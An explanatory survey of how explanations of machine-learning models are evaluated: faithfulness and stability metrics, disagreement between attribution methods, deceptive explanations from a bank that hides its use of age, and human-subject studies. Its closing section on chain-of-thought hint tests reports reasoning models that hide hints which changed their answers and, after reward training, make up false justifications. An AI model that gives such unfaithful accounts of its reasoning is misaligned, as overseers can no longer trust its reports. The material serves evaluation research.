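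Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement would remain even with better measurement, because an attribution can mean several things. "Debt: 3" could mean that the score would fall by 3 without the debt, that debt matters more than income, or that debt is one of the main reasons for the score. They propose that evaluators specify which changed inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results, and that they justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. Sarpong and Commey similarly propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions.

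### An example from loan refusals

US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. In their example, the profile has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for each factor.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a refused applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the refusal letter should explain where the application fell short. The official interpretation of the US rules lists a similar comparison as one acceptable method. By this argument, a bank that tests its refusal letters against the median approved applicant should consider using an approved applicant closer to the cut-off.

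They find it harder to decide how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
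| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries, because they have the highest Shapley values. But the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other two factors. If the record of her credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. A test that replaces one factor at a time would mark this notice as wrong.

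That test can fail too. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the test assigns no importance to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. In a notice meant to help applicants, reporting such pairs together would be sensible, as in "your short credit history combined with your heavy use of credit".

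### Access needed for each method and test

Checking an explanation often takes less access than producing it. If a bank supplies explanations made with Integrated Gradients, an auditor who sees only the model's probabilities can still run a deletion test on them. The table gives the minimum access for each method and test. "Scores" means output scores or probabilities, which require grey-box access if the product hides them.

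| Method or test | What the evaluator needs | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE | Scores for altered inputs | Black-box or grey-box |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | De facto white-box |
| Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity, OpenXAI's prediction gaps | The explanations, and scores for altered inputs | Black-box or grey-box |
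| Deletion with the baseline from Picard and colleagues | The explanations, gradients and activations | De facto white-box |
| ROAR | The training data, explanations for all of it, and the means to train new models | Outside-the-box, plus whatever the explanation method needs |
| Scrambled weights | The ability to change the weights and rerun the explanation method | De facto white-box |
| Shuffled labels | The training data, the model's design and the means to train a copy | Outside-the-box |
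| Models whose reasons are known | The explanation software and a model built for the test | None to the product's own model |

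## Testing whether explanations are stable and can be verified

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It is a kind of robustness in which the explanation, rather than the decision, should stay the same. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and gives her debt as the main reason. She corrects her stated income by £10, and the bank refuses her again, this time giving her income as the main reason. Either explanation might be faithful, but she would not know which one to act on.

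### Measuring stability

Yeh and colleagues, who defined infidelity, also defined *maximum sensitivity*, the largest change in an explanation within a small neighbourhood of the input:

Maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here E(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, and r is the size of the neighbourhood. A lower value means a more stable explanation. As with attacks, a search for the largest change gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

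People who use explanations often care more about the order of the features than about their exact scores. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines *rank agreement* as the share of the top k features that two explanations put in the same position. If one explanation ranks debt, income and postcode, and another ranks debt, postcode and income, they have the same top three features but agree only on the position of debt, so their rank agreement is 1/3. The measure can compare two methods, or one method's explanations before and after a change to the input.

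Evaluators should first run the explanation method twice on the same input. LIME and KernelSHAP usually sample random inputs, so their attributions can differ between identical runs. Taking more samples reduces this noise.

### Unstable but faithful explanations

An explanation can also be unstable because the model's behaviour itself changes. For example, suppose the explanation is the slope of the absolute-value function, f(x) = |x|. The slope is 1 at x = 0.01 and −1 at x = −0.01, while the output is 0.01 at both points and varies by at most 0.01 between them. The explanation reverses, but it is faithful at both points because increasing x raises the output at the first and lowers it at the second.

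The toy loan network has a similar corner where debt is half of income. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £14,900, an extra pound of income raises the score as much as an extra pound of debt lowers it. If she owes £15,100, an extra pound of debt lowers the score by more than an extra pound of income raises it, even though her probability of approval has only fallen from 0.953 to 0.951.

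*SmoothGrad* makes slopes more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. For the absolute-value function and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average slope is 0.08 at x = 0.01 and −0.08 at x = −0.01. A reader might conclude from these accurate averages that x hardly matters, even though moving x to 0.5 or −0.5 would raise the output by about 0.5.

An explanation method that gives every input the same attributions has a maximum sensitivity of zero, but it is useless because its attributions do not depend on the input or the model. A stability score therefore means little unless the evaluator also tests faithfulness.

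### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure the average change in an explanation instead of the largest. They call this average the *drift*, Δ, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

Explanation Reliability Index = 1/(1 + Δ)

The index gives a score of 1 when drift is zero and 0.5 when drift is 1. It has separate variants for random noise in the input, duplicated features, successive versions of a model, consecutive moments in time, and small shifts in the data. Most variants need only explanations for altered inputs, but comparing versions of a model requires the developer to supply those versions.

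Their benchmark, ERI-Bench, uses recordings of brain activity, movement data from smartphones, Norwegian electricity demand, and CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks on each dataset and averaged the results over ten random initialisations. The table shows some of the drift values. Lower values mean more stable explanations. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures the effect.

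| Method | Brain activity, noise | Brain activity, time | Electricity, noise | Electricity, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.024 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.012 | 0.977 | 0.875 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.997 | 0.937 |
| Random attributions | 7.066 | 0.004 | 6.356 | 0.006 |

Integrated Gradients scored about 0.98 for stability over time on brain activity but only 0.51 on electricity demand, so a method's stability on one task may not reliably predict its stability on another. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.99 for stability under noise, though it mainly highlighted edges. Sengupta and colleagues warn against directly comparing drift on images with drift on the other data.

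There are reasons to doubt the benchmark's numbers. Random attributions drifted less over time than the three real methods in the table, so the drift measure failed to identify uninformative explanations. One drift value reported for SHAP is negative, which the definition does not allow. The researchers' own method did best, with zero drift everywhere, but they say its drift is zero by construction.

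They also tested usefulness by measuring how well the top-ranked features predicted the outcome. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but its features explained none of the variation. A gradient-based explanation scored only 0.21, but its features explained 87%. This result is hard to reconcile with Sengupta and colleagues' description of reliability as necessary for a useful explanation.

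### Duplicated features and retrained models

Their test of duplicated features addresses a practical problem. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and the main reason is her low income, which takes 4 points off her score, while debt takes off 3. The bank then adds monthly income to the data, and the retrained classifier relies equally on annual and monthly income. Each now takes off 2 points and debt still takes off 3, so debt becomes the main reason, although her finances and score haven't changed. The bank could avoid this by adding up the attributions for features that carry the same information.

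*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models that each rely on a different one of the two features, so a ranking that stays the same across runs is wrong about one of the models. The only way to keep the ranking both faithful and stable is to leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. That seems a minor drawback in a refusal letter.

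### Explanation stability in encoders and decoders

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the stability of explanations for two kinds of language model. An *encoder*, such as BERT, converts a whole text into numbers, from which a final layer predicts a label. A *decoder*, such as Llama, predicts the next token, and the researchers calculated label probabilities from those predictions.

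They explained each prediction by occlusion, deleting one word at a time, so explaining a text of n words takes n + 1 queries. They call this setup black-box access, although it requires output probabilities.

They then altered the texts by adding typing errors, deleting or reordering words, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The *flip rate* is how often the most important word changed. Six models, three datasets, 200 texts from each dataset and 18 alterations per text gave 64,800 comparisons.

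| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

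The decoders' average flip rate was 73% lower than the encoders'. But the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, so the difference could be due to size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the lower flip rates of the larger decoders fit that explanation.

Most of the gap between encoders and decoders came from disruptive changes. When the researchers deleted words, the flip rate was 83% for encoders and 20% for decoders, but when they used synonyms or back-translation, it was 2–3% for both. Some flips after a deletion are correct, because the explanation has to change if the most important word is deleted. The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so this would have happened by chance in up to about 12% of cases.

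The decoders' explanations may also look more stable than they are. If a model is so confident that deleting any one word leaves the probability unchanged, all the words tie as the most important. The study breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so it could pick the same uninformative word before and after the change. Looking only at cases where the label stayed the same does not rule this out.

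The encoders' labels were very stable, and RoBERTa's never changed, even with up to a fifth of the words missing. Zhang and colleagues present this as robust decisions with unstable reasons. A classifier that barely used the text would produce the same pattern, so an evaluator who finds it should check the model's accuracy before concluding that the explanations are at fault.

Zhang and colleagues, who work at the software company Workday, say that auditors objected to encoder explanations there because correcting a typo significantly changed the stated reason for a risk flag. They recommend larger decoders for regulated uses, but estimate that generating explanations with the 70-billion-parameter model costs 636 times as much as one BERT prediction. They also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading.

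### Disagreement between explanation methods

Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

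The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods also tended to disagree more on loan data with 20 features than on criminal justice data with seven.

For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank agreement of 0.85 when they scored regions. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

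Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the criminal justice data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output changes with each feature, while the other two methods estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. As with the linear model f = 2p + q in the previous section, the two kinds of method can rank features differently and both be correct.

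Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to 25 participants from universities and companies, to see how people choose between them. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), and that one explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the one more faithful to the model.

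Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five gave no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness or something similar. The sample is too small to estimate how common each approach is.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because two methods can share the same flaw. As with tests of faithfulness, it makes more sense to choose a method by the explanation's purpose.

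### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can fail to answer simple questions about a model, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise her score. Their result applies under four conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
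- The method is *linear*, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The model could be any member of a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and bend elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

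SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For methods with these properties, no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee a higher rate of correct detections than of false alarms, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. The baseline is an income of £20,000 with a score of 0, and an applicant earns £40,000 and scores 1. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference between the two scores, which is 1. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a little more income would raise her score. In another, it rises to 1.2 at £36,000 and then falls to 1 at £40,000, so a little more income would lower it. The attribution is the same in both versions, so she cannot use it to work out whether earning more would help her.

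An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous, because the score could rise and then fall back to where it started. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of survival. That conclusion does not follow from the Shapley values alone.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work on the models that people normally train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

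Gradients reliably show whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the specific question directly. For example, to find out whether £2,000 more income would help an applicant, an evaluator can add £2,000 to the applicant's income and run the model again, which requires only queries.

The number of queries needed for a direct test grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether changing ten features by 5%, such as ten pixels in a watermark, could move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 queries give at least a 90% chance of detecting this, with no false alarms.

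### Why a customer cannot verify a single explanation

The explanation software discussed so far was meant to give honest explanations. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) consider a company that wants to hide the reasons for its decisions. They compare it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

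Suppose a bank refuses a 62-year-old applicant because of her age, but tells her that it refuses anyone with a debt above £15,000. She does owe more than that, so the explanation is consistent with everything she can check. The bank could automate such explanations by finding a second model that ignores age and also refuses her, then explaining that model instead. Such a model is easy to find because it has to match only one decision, and half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore age would refuse her.

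The deception becomes visible when a 49-year-old with the same debt and other finances gets a loan. Any model that uses a hidden feature must treat at least two cases that differ only in that feature differently. Finding such a pair proves that the model uses the feature, but failing to find one does not rule it out.

In a preprint, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), the same researchers estimated how often these pairs occur. They trained 30 small networks on German loan data and treated age, employment, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status as the features a bank might hide. Replacing all four with another person's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 107 random pairs for a 99% chance of finding one that exposes the bank. Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27% of decisions, so the evaluator would need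 about 1,700 pairs for the same chance.

An auditor with a programming interface could easily submit that many queries, but an applicant could not. The bank could also limit the number of queries or block anyone who seemed to be testing its model. Companies can design models to mislead explanation methods that rely on queries.

An evaluator with the weights could generate explanations independently and test as many pairs as necessary, provided the bank uses those weights. The code for the explanation software would show whether the software explains that model or a substitute. With records of past decisions and explanations, the evaluator could also search for similar applicants whom the bank treated differently. Even if the weights showed that the model ignores age, the evaluator would have to check for features that stand in for it, such as the length of an applicant's credit history.

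## Testing explanations on people

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, and stability tests compare it with other explanations. Because these tests don't involve readers, they can't show that an explanation helps anyone.

More faithful explanations may not help people understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations of varying correctness and asked them to predict an AI system's decisions. People did worse when the explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. Even fully correct explanations helped only some participants predict accurately. A developer who raised a method's correctness from 55% to 70% could therefore report a better score without helping any users.

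### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. For example, loan officers could decide on real applications with and without explanations.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Volunteers could say which of two explanations is better, or predict the model's decision.
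- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. A formal measure, such as the number of factors in an explanation, stands in for its quality.

The first level gives the strongest evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the third level to be most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people benefit from the kind of explanation it favours.

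Researchers often don't test explanation methods on people. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced such methods. One in five tested the method on users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing.

Nauta and colleagues collect arguments against relying on user studies. The results are seldom replicable, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, even if a less intuitive one better reflects the network. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. It would be sensible to use automated metrics to discard the worst methods before testing the rest on people.

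### Predicting the model's answers

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. In a *forward simulation* test, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In a *counterfactual simulation* test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a change to the input. For example, they might see why the model refused an applicant who owes £21,500, and predict whether it would approve her if she owed £15,000. The evaluator measures the gain in accuracy:

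Gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out ways to succeed at such tests without understanding the model. LIME explanations include the predicted probability, so participants could read the model's prediction from the explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Participants could also do well by guessing the true answer if the model was usually right, so the researchers chose inputs on which it was right half the time.

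Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. They predict its output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They repeat the predictions from step 2.

The study tested five explanation methods on models that classified film reviews or predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. A method that compares each input with a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18.

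These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but practice may have contributed, because participants answered the same questions twice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The researchers found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether an explanation helped. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

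Some researchers save money by using language models instead of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations. If a model can work out the answer from the input alone, its success doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

People who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions with its help. To test their decisions, an evaluator gives them advice that is sometimes wrong and measures how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

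Suppose loan officers review 100 applications, and the classifier gives the right advice on 80 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total advice accepted | 72 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The explanations make the officers more trusting, but their decisions are no better, because they accept four more correct pieces of advice and four more incorrect ones.

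Explanations can raise people's accuracy without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice were right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raised the officers' acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points, the officers would get eight more decisions right and two more wrong, and their accuracy would rise by six points. Evaluators should therefore report acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

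*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a pattern like the one in the table. Participants who trusted the system more were less likely to ignore good advice but more likely to follow bad advice. The two effects cancelled out, so trust did not significantly improve performance.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy on one kind of decision changes. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people decided whether to grant parole. Their accuracy was about 60% whether they worked alone, with AI advice, or with advice and explanations of its fairness. But when they had the explanations, a larger share of their decisions to deny parole were correct.

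### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies, and in all of them the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

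Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly. Participants earned a bonus for more than 90% accuracy, so they could not get it by copying the model.

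Unaided people scored 82% on beer reviews. People who saw the model's advice and its confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations gave 88%, not a significant difference, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks. Explanations that highlighted phrases chosen by a person did not significantly help either.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews, so the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on it less.

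Explanations can sometimes prompt people to reconsider their answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how patients might read radiology reports, explanations of wrong AI predictions led some people to change a wrong answer to the right one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether showing people a model's weights helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight features, but everyone saw the same apartments and virtually the same predictions.

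As expected, people predicted the model's output best when they could see the weights of the two-feature version. However, they did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. One measure of this was the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes the estimate to $900,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

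The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The exception was an experiment in which people estimated the prices before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. This fits the researchers' theory that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. However, the researchers tested only one type of model, and the participants were lay people.

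### Reviews of many studies

In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined results from studies of classification tasks. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference, and the effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias.

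Two medical reviews give different impressions of how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found improved diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. Part of the gap may be due to what the studies compared. In one of the 34, diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when AI assistance included explanations, but some of that gain may have come from the AI's advice. To isolate the effect of explanations, a study has to compare advice that includes them with the same advice without them.

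Explanations probably help most when they give people information they could not see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text in one study. In the other, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations gave them little new information. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that provide the information they lack.

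It may be better still to have people and the AI judge independently, then combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used data from 1,423 people in 16 experimental conditions, some from Bansal and colleagues, in which people received explained AI advice. Combining independent judgements was more accurate than giving people explained advice in 11 conditions and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone did little better than chance.

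### Interviews, think-aloud sessions and expert review

Accuracy scores rarely show why an explanation failed. To find out, evaluators can interview users or run *think-aloud sessions*, in which users say what they are thinking while they work. They can also run a structured expert review, in which several specialists assess the same explanations against a fixed list of questions. For example, three loan officers might each read 50 refusal letters and record whether the reason given is specific and whether the applicant could act on it.

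Researchers usually analyse the answers by labelling them with *codes*, such as "used the explanation to check the model". Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information. Two researchers read some of the answers, agreed on a list of defined codes, and applied it to a larger sample.

If two people apply the codes differently, the counts mean little, so researchers measure their agreement. *Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance:

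κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply a code to 10 of 100 answers, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90% agreement. Bansal and colleagues report 93% agreement and an average kappa of 0.71. But both coders read only two of every 30 answers, so these figures come from a small sample.

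In the coded answers, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 used the highlighted words to skim the review. The explanations may therefore have saved some people time, which an accuracy score would not measure.

Sessions with professionals can also show what kind of explanation they want. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes think-aloud sessions on sepsis treatment in which clinicians found comparisons between treatments especially persuasive. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations helped less experienced staff but took extra effort and risked confirming what clinicians already believed.

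What people say about a model can differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them, but they followed both models equally closely. Interviews are therefore better for finding problems than for measuring how much an explanation helps.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

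Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that evaluators should consider. The first six in the table concern an explanation's content, the next three its presentation and the last three its user. The right-hand column lists a suggested test for each.

| Property | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it faithful to the model? | Deletion or infidelity |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Compare its predictions with the model's |
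| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Repeated runs |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Maximum sensitivity |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain why this outcome occurred and not another? | Counterfactual simulation |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use concepts that people understand? | Interviews |
| Compactness | Is it short? | Count the factors |
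| Composition | Is the format clear? | Try several formats on readers |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain the model or explanation is? | Compare stated probabilities with results |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? | Real tasks with real users |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Ratings or expert review |
| Controllability | Can the user influence it? | Think-aloud sessions |

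A simulation or reliance test measures the combined effect of several properties of an explanation. If applicants cannot predict the model's decisions from a refusal letter, the letter may be wrong, too long or full of unfamiliar terms. Interviews can help to distinguish problems of length from problems of vocabulary, but they cannot detect whether the letter is wrong.

### What participants cannot judge

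Tests on people need little access to the model. An outside evaluator can show participants the inputs, outputs and explanations that users normally see, and ask whether the explanations are clear and useful. To test whether participants rely on the model appropriately, the evaluator also needs the correct answers.

Participants cannot tell from this material whether a convincing explanation is faithful. A bank could hide its use of age by blaming debt in a clearly written letter. Nauta and colleagues note that an explanation may also look unreasonable either because it is wrong or because it faithfully describes an unreasonable model.

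A simulation test can expose such letters if it includes two applicants who differ only in age, because participants who believe the letters will predict the same decision for both. But an evaluator who doesn't suspect that age matters may not include such a pair.

Access to a model's internals can help an evaluator choose test cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues picked the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Showing participants the same weights made them worse at noticing the model's mistake.

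## Checking the reasons language models give for their answers

A language model can explain an answer afterwards, when someone asks, or in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. The model generates a chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and may leave out something that affected the answer, even if the text reads like a record of how the model reached it. Fluent writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to that process, so evaluators change the prompt or the reasoning and observe the effect on the model's output.

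### The hint test

The most common test plants a reason for the answer and checks whether the model admits to it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

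Faithfulness rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

If the hint changes 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

A model that is partly guessing will sometimes pick the hinted answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. Guan, Wang and colleagues correct for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* using how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint (p₁) and without it (p₀).

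Minimum share of hinted answers caused by the hint = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model guesses among four options, so p₀ is 25%. When given the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so p₁ is 80% + 20% × 25% = 85%. The hint must have caused at least 0.60/0.85 = 71% of the hinted answers. The evaluator takes the share of hinted answers in which the reasoning reveals the hint's influence, divides it by this fraction, and caps the result at 1. If that share is 40%, the corrected rate is 57%.

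The correction makes the score too high. In this example, the hint caused 80 of every 85 hinted answers, but a model that acknowledged it in 60 of them would get a perfect score.

### Results and their limits

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of the test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

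In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models would acknowledge hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When training rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, they acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time. They often made up false justifications instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

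Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The rates at which the models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with the models' size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it.

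He also scored the same responses in two ways. One used a language model to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
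| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is largest for the professor hint, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% on the second method, after scores of 39% and 75%, so a faithfulness rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the hints and the judge.

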